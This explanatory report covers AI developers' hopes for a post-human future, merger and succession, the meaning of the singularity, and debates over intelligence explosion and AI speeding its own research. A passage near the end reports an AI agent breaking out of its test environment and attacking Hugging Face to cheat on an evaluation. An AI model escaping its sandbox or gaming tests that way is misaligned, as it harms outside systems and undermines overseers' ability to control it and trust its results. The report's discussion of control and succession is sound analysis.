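# The post-human future that some AI developers welcome, and the hazards critics see in it

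## Which AI developers expect a post-human future

In a post-human future, ordinary biological humans are no longer the most capable thinkers on Earth. Machines might overtake them, some people might use machines to become more than human, or both. Some of the people who built and financed modern artificial intelligence (AI) expect such a future, and some look forward to it. They tend to say it will begin with the technological singularity, a hypothesised turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can follow, predict or control.

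Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who has long predicted that the singularity will arrive in about 2045, expects people to merge with AI. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he describes thinking machines as "a way of us expanding who we are". Elon Musk, whose companies make both AI models and brain implants, wrote on 5 October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", in a post reprinted in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* by the philosopher Émile Torres (2026). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, and Musk was referring to humanity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the same image in 2017 when he said that humans could serve as the bootloader and fade away, or could work out "what a successful merge looks like".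 *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes that passage alongside Altman's newer, milder statements. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024).

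These four want different things. Kurzweil hopes to take part in whatever comes next, while Sutton's view allows for a future without people.

### The main terms

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Developers usually place it one step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) distinguishes AGI, which can match human performance at all tasks, from superintelligence, which can go far beyond it.

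A posthuman is a being that is descended from humans or made by them, and whose capacities go far beyond any present human's. A person whose altered body had stopped ageing and whose memory never failed might count, and so might a mind that ran entirely as software. Transhumanism is the view that humans may, and perhaps should, use technology to go beyond their biological limits. A transhumanist need not care much about AI. The investor Peter Thiel wants technology to change people's hearts, minds and whole bodies, but he does not want to become a program. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes his reply in a newspaper interview, "I'd rather have my body."

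Brain-computer interfaces and uploading come up repeatedly. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Most of the devices in trials are medical, and let a paralysed person move a cursor or produce speech. Uploading would copy or transfer a person's mind into software. In the usual account, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, model every cell, and run the model so that it turned the same inputs into the same outputs as the original. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Altman nonetheless joined about 25 people who signed up in 2018 with Nectome, a company that proposed to preserve brains for later digitisation. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* repeats what he said at the time: "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

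In this report, merger means joining a human mind with AI so that the two work as one. It ranges from heavy daily reliance on a chatbot to full uploading. Succession means AI replacing humans as the leading form of intelligence, and successionists are the people who welcome it. Succession does not require humans to die out. Some successionists accept that they will, while others picture them living on in comfort with no say in where the world is going.

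### Four hoped-for outcomes

Developers who talk about life after superintelligence describe at least four different futures: AI remains a tool, humans merge with AI, AI takes humanity's place, or humans and posthumans live side by side. They often switch between these futures, sometimes within one interview, so it helps to ask of each statement who would be in charge and whether any ordinary humans would be left.

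Mustafa Suleyman holds the first view more firmly than any other head of a large AI division. He co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, where the stated aim is "a subordinate, controllable AI" that leaves humanity "at the top of the food chain". This means systems for particular fields, such as medical diagnosis or energy, with real limits on how far they act on their own. Fortune (2025) described the word "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with OpenAI and Meta. His tone has since sharpened. Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he criticised Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for treating AI like an ethical human, and warned that this could produce a technology nobody can control. He also holds that AI systems are not conscious and, as Fortune quotes him, "that is how they must remain".

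In the 2025 essay, Suleyman concedes a difficulty for the tool view: nobody has a reassuring answer to how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers. A company can make the problem easier for itself by keeping each of its systems narrow, but this doesn't stop a competitor from building a general one. Suleyman also grants that less safe designs might develop faster.

On 1 May 2026 Altman also wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". Torres reads this as reassurance for a public frightened by layoffs, and points out that in 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* of uploading brains into the cloud, "I'd love that." Altman's position may have changed less than either the statement or the criticism suggests. The statement rejects AI replacing people, but it doesn't rule out people merging with AI, which would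 be a form of augmentation. It is therefore compatible with the hope of merging set out in the 2017 essay "The Merge".

Kurzweil is the clearest advocate of merger, and has some stake in the hardware as an adviser to Subsense, a brain-computer interface company. The position of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is less clear. He has written that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" and that they carry risks. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, reads the passage as a sign that transcendence is the end-goal. The passage doesn't support that reading, because Amodei only lists uploading among the things that powerful AI might make possible, and a person can expect a technology without wanting to live in it.

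Sutton is a successionist, and by most accounts so is Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI and protect human consciousness as "speciesist", meaning that they favour humans merely for being human. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which Page contends that digital life is the next step in "cosmic evolution" and that restraining it would be wrong. The evidence for Page's views deserves less weight than the evidence for Sutton's, because Sutton has argued his case publicly, while Page's opinions are known mostly from other people's memories of arguments with him.

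Musk's position is less clear than the reaction to his October post suggests. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Musk wrote in 2014 that he hoped humans were *not* just a biological boot loader. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the new post as recasting that warning into a possible success, with the safety concerns still in place. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, by contrast, called the post terrifying and concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. But Musk did not say in the post what would happen to humans after they had served as the boot loader.

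Musk said more in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson two weeks later, which Huxiu published in an edited Chinese version as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). In it, he doubts that humans could keep final control of machines vastly smarter than they are. He says superintelligence would treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without bothering to rule them. He still counts AI as a threat to human survival and hopes that a curious, truth-seeking AI would find humanity worth keeping. Musk therefore expects succession in the sense defined above and hopes that humans will survive it. Whether he also welcomes it depends on how much weight one gives the word "success" in a one-line post.

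A related hope is "handover", in which humans would build an AI, satisfy themselves that it was benevolent, and then let it run the world for their benefit. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) finds versions of this idea in the writing of the blogger Scott Alexander and in *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent AI safety researchers. People who favour handover often see themselves as protecting humanity from extinction, and would dislike being grouped with Sutton. But an AI that directs civilisation has become the leading intelligence, however kindly it behaves. Handover is therefore a form of succession, one that humans are meant to consent to, though it is far from clear who has been asked.

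The remaining possibility is coexistence, in which posthumans arrive and ordinary humans live beside them with some real power of their own. Torres thinks this would be unstable. Posthumans would run science, the economy and politics, Torres argues, so ordinary humans would contribute nothing that posthumans needed. Humans would still use land and energy that posthumans could put to other ends, and so would not last long. These premises are plausible if posthumans are as capable as their advocates say, but the conclusion also requires that such powerful beings would keep humans only if humans were useful. Anyone who hopes for a benevolent superintelligence rejects that premise, since people look after many creatures that do nothing for them. But people have also driven many species to extinction without meaning to. Coexistence would depend on the goodwill of posthumans, which humans would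 have no way to enforce.

### Where the ideas came from

People hoped for a close partnership with computers before they hoped to merge with them. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who later funded much early American computer research, published "Man-Computer Symbiosis". His proposal involved no implants. People would set goals and ask questions, while computers did the routine work that takes up most of a researcher's day. But Licklider also thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he saw the partnership as an interim stage that might last ten years or five hundred. The paper is therefore an early source for both the view of AI as a tool and the view of AI as a successor to humans.

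In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described two routes to the same post-human future. Intelligent robots could succeed humans as their offspring and heirs, or a surgeon might move a living person's mind into a computer piece by piece. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) traces today's technological utopianism to Moravec and Kurzweil, and to their promise that technology can free the mind from the body.

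Around the same time, a small Californian movement, the Extropians, built a philosophy of life on these ideas. Max More and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and an institute in 1992. Their mailing list introduced many future researchers to transhumanism, which More defined as a class of philosophies that guide people "towards a posthuman condition". Kurzweil then brought the subject to a wide audience, mainly through *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005.

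These ideas attracted investors, and by 2016 the dispute over whether humans should merge with machines or be succeeded by them had become a dispute between companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of superintelligence, but within a year he began to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be kind. From 2006 the institute ran the Singularity Summits, with backing from Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, spoke at the 2010 summit and used the occasion to approach Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The following year Musk, alarmed by Page's willingness to let machines take over, helped found OpenAI with Altman and others. In 2016 Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in part so that humans could keep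 up with AI by connecting to it.

### The TESCREAL label

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, call this lineage TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians believe that the singularity is coming and that people should work to make it go well. Modern cosmists want minds to spread through the universe. The rationalists are an online community, formed largely around Yudkowsky's writing, that tries to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence to find how to do the most good, and longtermists hold that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority.

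Gebru and Torres claim that these seven movements share members, funders and ideas, descend in part from twentieth-century eugenics, and together drive the race to build AGI. Torres has since defined the label more broadly, as a name for "the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview".

The historical part of the claim is the best supported, since the same few people appear at the magazines, the summits and the companies. But the label "TESCREAList" also covers people who are trying to stop one another, so it is almost no guide to whether someone would build superintelligence, pause its development, merge with machines or hand over to them. Yudkowsky now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, which the leading laboratories are racing to build. Musk and Page fell out over whether machines should replace people. Many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and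 have no opinion about posthumans.

Torres accepts that the disputes are real but argues that most of those involved agree that posthumans should take over, and disagree about whether the posthumans should be transformed versions of us or separate machines. This argument has some force for the distant future, since Yudkowsky too has spoken warmly of a civilisation of digital minds. It is weaker for the individuals in this section. Torres calls Altman and others "pro-extinctionists" because Torres expects ordinary humans to die out if posthumans arrive. But that prediction does not show that Altman wants humans to die out, and his stated reason for wanting to merge with machines is survival.

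### How common these views are

Nobody knows what share of AI developers would welcome joining their minds to machines or having machines take humanity's place. The large surveys of AI researchers cover when machines will match humans and how good or bad the results are likely to be, but not whether either of these changes would be good.

*After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?*, by the market-research firm Emerj, is the closest thing to a count. Emerj's founder, Daniel Faggella, advocates post-human intelligence and later hosted a symposium on it. The firm asked 32 researchers with doctorates, almost all of them in AI, what part humans would play once machines had far surpassed them. About 63% thought humans would still have a role, 33% thought it could go either way, and one person was sure that humans would become irrelevant. More specifically, 22% expected humans to remain managers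 or users of AI tools, and 30% expected them to find a niche alongside other intelligences. Tijn van der Zant, one of those who expected a niche, imagined humans "enhanced and unenhanced, virtual and in physical appearance", with unequal influence over what happened next.

Emerj's *How Will We Reach the Singularity?* reports that in the same interviews 19%, or five people, expected the singularity to come about through the joining of humans and machines. The figures for humanity's role fit 17, 9 and 1 answers out of 27, which suggests that some of the 32 respondents gave no usable reply and that one changed answer would shift a result by nearly four percentage points. The interviews are also old, with forecast periods that begin in 2021, before the public had used ChatGPT. Most importantly, Emerj asked respondents what they expected, not what they wanted. Joscha Bach, another respondent,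 said that human minds could compete with optimised AI only by changing in ways that would "remove all relevant traces of humanity". He was predicting something that closely resembles succession, but someone who dreads that outcome could equally make the same prediction.

The only evidence of what AI developers want, as opposed to what they predict, is testimony. Teslo, a writer who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who thought humans would probably be permanently disempowered under a benevolent AI. The employee did not prefer this outcome, but considered it "much better" than everyone dying. Teslo met this attitude often enough to call it common. Outright successionism, the view that humanity could acceptably disappear if something better took its place, seemed rarer. Teslo had overheard people express it, but judged that most people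 in the field want humans to survive. Any headcount needs to separate people who welcome a post-human future from those who are resigned to it, because both can describe it in the same words in casual conversation.

Other observers disagree about how many AI developers hold this view. In an interview that Torres cites, Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told *Vox* that he had met many AI workers who believe "it would be good to wipe out people". Suleyman finds it "crazy to have to actually declare" that superintelligence should not replace our species, and sees many signs that others disagree; Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI Chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says "it's crazy to actually declare"* gives the full remark. The *Wall Street Journal* essay, however, calls the successionist position "niche", though with influential believers. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has spent long periods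 among Silicon Valley's AI workers and interviewed many of them off the record, doubts that most, or even many, people in the laboratories prefer AI to humans.

Sun's judgement probably deserves the most weight of these, because it rests on sustained reporting and supports a less dramatic account. Startling remarks are also repeated more than ordinary ones, so a collection of them will make a rare opinion look common. Open successionists are most likely a small minority of developers. People resigned to some kind of handover are probably much more numerous, and the number who hope to merge with AI is unknown. Even a small minority can matter when it includes a co-founder of Google and a Turing Award winner. In the interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, Sun adds that successionist belief makes progress on safety policy very hard even though it is uncommon.

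## What the technological singularity means

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the technological term to this usage. Amnon Eden, who co-edited an early scholarly collection on the subject, thinks a black hole, whose boundary hides what is inside, is a closer model. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history in the 1950s. A colleague recalled him talking about technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before.

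Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Later writers proposed more specific causes, and the usual short definition combines several of their claims. An announcement that the singularity has arrived can therefore be true in one sense and false in another.

### Four senses of the word

Kurzweil's best-known use of "singularity" refers to accelerating change. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that people use existing tools to make better ones, which speed up the next round of invention. Success also attracts more resources, so the rate of growth itself grows. For his main evidence, he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Each technology eventually reached its limits,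 but another replaced it. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace.

In Kurzweil's account, the singularity is the stretch of the technological growth curve that looks vertical to an unaided human. He says the growth rates stay finite. But an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere. The past looks flat and the future looks vertical from any point on it, so the curve alone doesn't determine when the singularity happens.

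An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Human intelligence would soon fall far behind, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". People who repeat that line often leave out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers treats this loop of machines designing better machines as the core meaning of "singularity". The loop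 starts only when machines can do their designers' work. Kurzweil's curve could keep rising for some time before then, with humans doing all the inventing.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used "singularity" to mean a limit on foresight, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared it to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such trials much faster still would leave people about as able to follow events as animals are now. He thought his fellow novelists had noticed this limit first, because their attempts to imagine the future kept running into "an opaque wall". He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human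 intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

If the singularity is a horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future, people who welcome that future cannot know it will be good. Kurzweil replies that people can reason abstractly well enough to say meaningful things about life afterwards. He is partly right, because someone who knew what a superintelligence was trying to achieve might foresee the broad result, just as a weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the moves. But developers have no reliable way to establish the aims of a system far more capable than they are.

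Kurzweil also uses "singularity" for a transformation of humans themselves. He predicts human-level AI in 2029 and a merger of humans with AI in 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Kurzweil told Science Friday that the 2029 prediction dates from 1999. His description of what will happen in 2045 has varied more. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, while the Next Big Idea Club's summary of his 2024 book gives the gain as a millionfold. Kurzweil mainly added the timetable to Vinge's idea. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, calls merger Kurzweil's twist, but Vinge had already listed close links between humans and computers as a route to superhuman intelligence, and thought it might be easier to build up from human minds than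 to create AI from nothing.

These ideas are compatible only in their modest forms, as Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If progress follows a curve smooth enough to date inventions decades ahead, there is no horizon beyond which the future is unpredictable. If self-improving machines take over research, progress will leave that curve, and past trends will be of little use for predicting the year 2099. Kurzweil's timetable has this problem, because he expects machines to match humans in 2029 and then extends the trend to 2045.

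Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, defines a singularity as a combination of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, a definition meant to cover every careful account. Rapid growth alone does not qualify, and neither does a superintelligence that arrives as one more step in a long development. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence but sees no reason to think it would matter more than earlier increases in complexity, so by Eden's definition he rejects the singularity. Kurzweil is harder to place because he writes of a rupture in human history but denies any rupture in the mathematics. Eden can include him by letting the discontinuity last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, but this makes the condition rather weak, since the Industrial Revolution was also a turning point that took decades.

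Eden distinguishes a singularity of machines, which people mostly fear, from a singularity of enhanced humans, which people mostly welcome. This helps explain why enthusiasts and critics are so often arguing about different things. The division is a little too neat to describe the developers' views, though. Kahn reports that Musk and Altman have both seen merging with machines as the only hope of controlling superintelligent ones, so they expect both superintelligent machines and enhanced humans.

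### Why the growth curve matters

Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on how much a gain in capability speeds up further gains. Let x be the capability of the best AI systems, starting at 1, and let k be 0.1. Time can be measured in any unit.

If a system's capability x grows at the rate kx, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. This growth is exponential, and with k = 0.1 and a starting value of 1, x = e^(0.1t). At time 10, x is about 2.7. It doubles about every seven units of time and never becomes infinite.

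If capability x grows at the rate kx², a system that is twice as capable improves four times as fast. With k = 0.1 and a starting capability of 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.1t). Capability takes 5 units of time to reach 2, another 2.5 to reach 4, and another 1.25 to reach 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the intervals add up to 10, and x grows without limit as t approaches 10. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth and call the point t = 10 a singularity.

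If x grows at the rate k√x, a system must become four times as capable to improve twice as fast. Then x = (1 + 0.05t)², which is only 2.25 at time 10. Absolute progress still speeds up, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

| Time | Rate k√x | Rate kx | Rate kx² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

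The dispute over the intelligence explosion is largely about whether returns to intelligence rise, stay constant or diminish as AI improves. Returns rise if a 10% gain in capability speeds up progress by more than 10%, and they diminish if it speeds up progress by less. If the speedup stays above 10%, even by a small margin, an explosion eventually follows. For example, if capability x grows at a rate of k times x to the power 1.1, it becomes infinite at time 100. At time 2, however, the three cases differ by less than 4%, so early measurements are a poor guide to which one applies to AI.

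Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would limit how far intelligence could grow, and argues only that the limit is probably far above human ability. He also separates an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed. If chip speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are AI systems running on those chips, the next doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole series takes four years. Faster thinking is not the same as better thinking, though. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thoughts, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

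A hyperbola can fit past growth well and still predict the future badly. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a famous model published in 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion, and the philosopher David Thorstad cites the case as a warning in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

### Chalmers's argument

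Chalmers gave Good's idea its most careful statement. He distinguishes AI that is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI that is more intelligent than any human, and superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be greater-than-human AI soon after, absent defeaters.
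3. If there is greater-than-human AI, there will be superintelligence soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is something that keeps intelligent beings from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. He keeps this definition narrow because the conclusion would be almost empty if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence.

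For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to imitate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Someone who believes that a non-physical mind controls the brain can reject the first argument. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, and a machine with superintelligent output would change the world whether or not it was conscious, so people who think machines cannot really understand anything can still accept both arguments.

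In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. The premise of human-level AI needs much less defending now. Kahn reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model. The papers addressed more than 370 open problems, including some of the most famous conjectures in the field. This is far beyond what an average human can do, although mathematics is only one kind of thinking.

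The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Having babies reliably produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain has a similar limit, since a more accurate copy would be no smarter than the original. Machine learning is different, because engineers can improve the learning method and extend the training. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that humans are at or near the upper limit of intelligence, as an opponent could argue, and the mathematical results make it even less likely.

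The argument depends most on its third premise. Chalmers imagines a chain in which each system designs a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed ratio. The chain continues only if greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% better than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as capable as the starting point. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and keep halving, the total improvement is only about 21%, even over infinitely many generations.

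Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and gives two main answers. He expects a 10% gain in ability to lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He suggests that a small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. He also argues that even if intelligence stalled, a modest gain in it combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects.

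Chalmers thinks the argument requires only some ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about. It doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. The link might be weak, so an explosion in programming skill might not bring wisdom, happiness or political judgement. He thinks the most likely thing to stop a singularity is a decision by humans or the machines not to have one.

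### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that anyone has shown their intelligence would then keep growing at the rate a singularity requires. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers the claim of such rapid growth extraordinary and asks for extraordinary evidence.

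That demand is more justified for Bostrom's model than for Chalmers's argument, because Chalmers allows decades for the last step. A hundredfold gain in thirty years is about 17% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. Thorstad still gives several reasons to doubt that such growth would last thirty years.

One reason to doubt that a singularity will happen is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars companies spent on research. By the 2000s the figure was less than one. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, only by using vastly more labour and money, because their research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. In Thorstad's view, giving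 the work to machines would not help much, because the problems themselves are hard, whoever works on them.

The chip figures can also support the other side. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. If AI systems did the research, and each doubling of computing power raised their research ability by more than 14%, effort would grow faster than difficulty and progress would speed up. Thorstad calls the increase in spending unsustainable, which is a fair point about human researchers, who take decades to raise and train, but a weaker one about software that a company can copy.

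Much therefore depends on how much extra computing power improves research ability, and Thorstad has another objection on this point. Transistor counts rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If research ability behaves the same way, each doubling of computing power adds a fixed amount, which eventually represents a gain of less than 14%.

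But whether growth is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Chalmers anticipated this problem, noting that an argument that works on one measure of intelligence can fail on a rescaled one. Thorstad invites believers to supply a better measure, and the most relevant one would be how fast AI systems can improve AI.

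The objection to an intelligence explosion that has held up best is that bottlenecks would slow it. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. AI research needs factories, electricity and experiments that take time to run, and greater intelligence would speed up some of these much less than others. Thorstad points out that the best transistors are only about ten atoms across and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that another technology would take over, as others had before. Chalmers expects there to be enough energy for many generations of machines. Both may be right about the long run, but a ten-year delay while companies build power stations would be enough to prevent an explosion within eighteen months.

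Thorstad is also right about Turing. A single example from the very beginning of computing cannot show what returns are like after the easy discoveries are gone. Nor does it link intelligence to design ability very firmly, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been just as intelligent without being able to design a computer. Chalmers's third premise is therefore plausible but unproven. However, Thorstad goes too far when he says the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial, because his evidence comes almost entirely from a period when humans did the research.

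### The declarations of 2026

Several technology leaders said in 2026 that the singularity had already begun. Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Altman told a podcast in July that "this is the moment". In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January and that they had been running the company on that basis. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity".

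These statements have some support as claims about accelerating change. Stripe told Kahn that from January it saw sustained jumps in many of its figures. The number of companies incorporating through its service more than doubled. New sign-ups rose 50% in a year, the largest increase in its history, and the median new business earned 50% more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. Census data show a 20% rise in one-person firms since 2025, with little change in larger ones. Analysts at the Nasdaq Economic Institute attribute the rise to AI agents. But Stripe's customers are not typical of the economy, and one year's jump could be a single step up rather than a lasting acceleration. The Collisons themselves called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

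Clark's claim comes closest to Vinge's horizon. Clark quoted Vinge as defining the singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up, a milder definition than a point where every model fails. Mathematics arguably meets the milder definition already, since mathematicians expect to need months or years to understand the proofs that OpenAI released in October. Altman's statement fits the horizon badly, because he added that the result would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", and nobody could know that if prediction had failed.

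None of the declarations meets Kurzweil's standard of human transformation. They also fall short of Eden's definition, because only one of his three features, acceleration, is clearly present. Altman in effect gave up discontinuity in a 2025 essay that described a "gentle singularity" in which remarkable abilities gradually become routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that any new ability can then count as a further sign that the singularity has arrived, which makes the claim easy to assert and very hard to refute.

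Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, applied a stricter test. Shortly before Altman spoke, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Jackson accepted that the agent had crossed a boundary, but noted that it was still pursuing a task humans had set and that OpenAI was able to shut it down. This is a good reason to deny that humans have lost control of AI, but it does not settle whether an intelligence explosion has begun, because Good's loop could run for some time on machines that did only what their designers asked.

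### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

An intelligence explosion would show up first inside the AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate.

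That is a striking rise for six months, but Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research is going. Suppose Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before. Research would then take 74% of the original time, making it only about 35% faster. This is Thorstad's bottleneck again. Under the same assumption, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work. The calculation leaves out any help Claude gives with work humans lead, so the real effect could be larger. It could also be smaller, if people spend much of the time they save checking results.

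Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, so writing code was evidently not the main constraint. The laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited extra computing power and organisational investment.

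Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both accounts can be true. AI might contribute a large part of each new model's improvement while the overall pace stays the same, if older sources of improvement are yielding less. Or the pace may have increased after the October report. The report deserves more weight for now, because it rests on measurements and its findings were less impressive than the company would have liked. Together with Anthropic's estimate, it suggests that the loop Good described has begun, with humans still doing much of the work. Neither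 company has published evidence that each cycle is faster than the last.

Even an explosion in AI capability might change society slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence must follow. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. Chalmers allowed for this possibility, that abilities may be only weakly linked, so that one improves quickly while others do not.

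Vinge would have answered that competition forces the pace, because he thought every advance in automation was so valuable that a country or company that held back would lose to one that did not. The one-person firms in the census data give this some support, since their owners did not wait for large organisations to reform. But starting an online business takes far less permission than changing a hospital, a court or a power grid. A new brain implant has to go through trials in living patients, which would take time even if a machine could design the implant in an afternoon. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, Kurzweil's merger might not happen by 2045 even if superintelligence arrives on schedule.

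## What merging with AI would consist of

Altman wrote in his 2017 essay "The Merge" that the merger had already begun, because phones, social feeds and search engines were shaping what people did, felt and thought. He suggested that it could go further if people put electrodes into their brains, or if everyone became close friends with a chatbot. Someone who wants one of these could easily dread the other.

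### The degrees of merger

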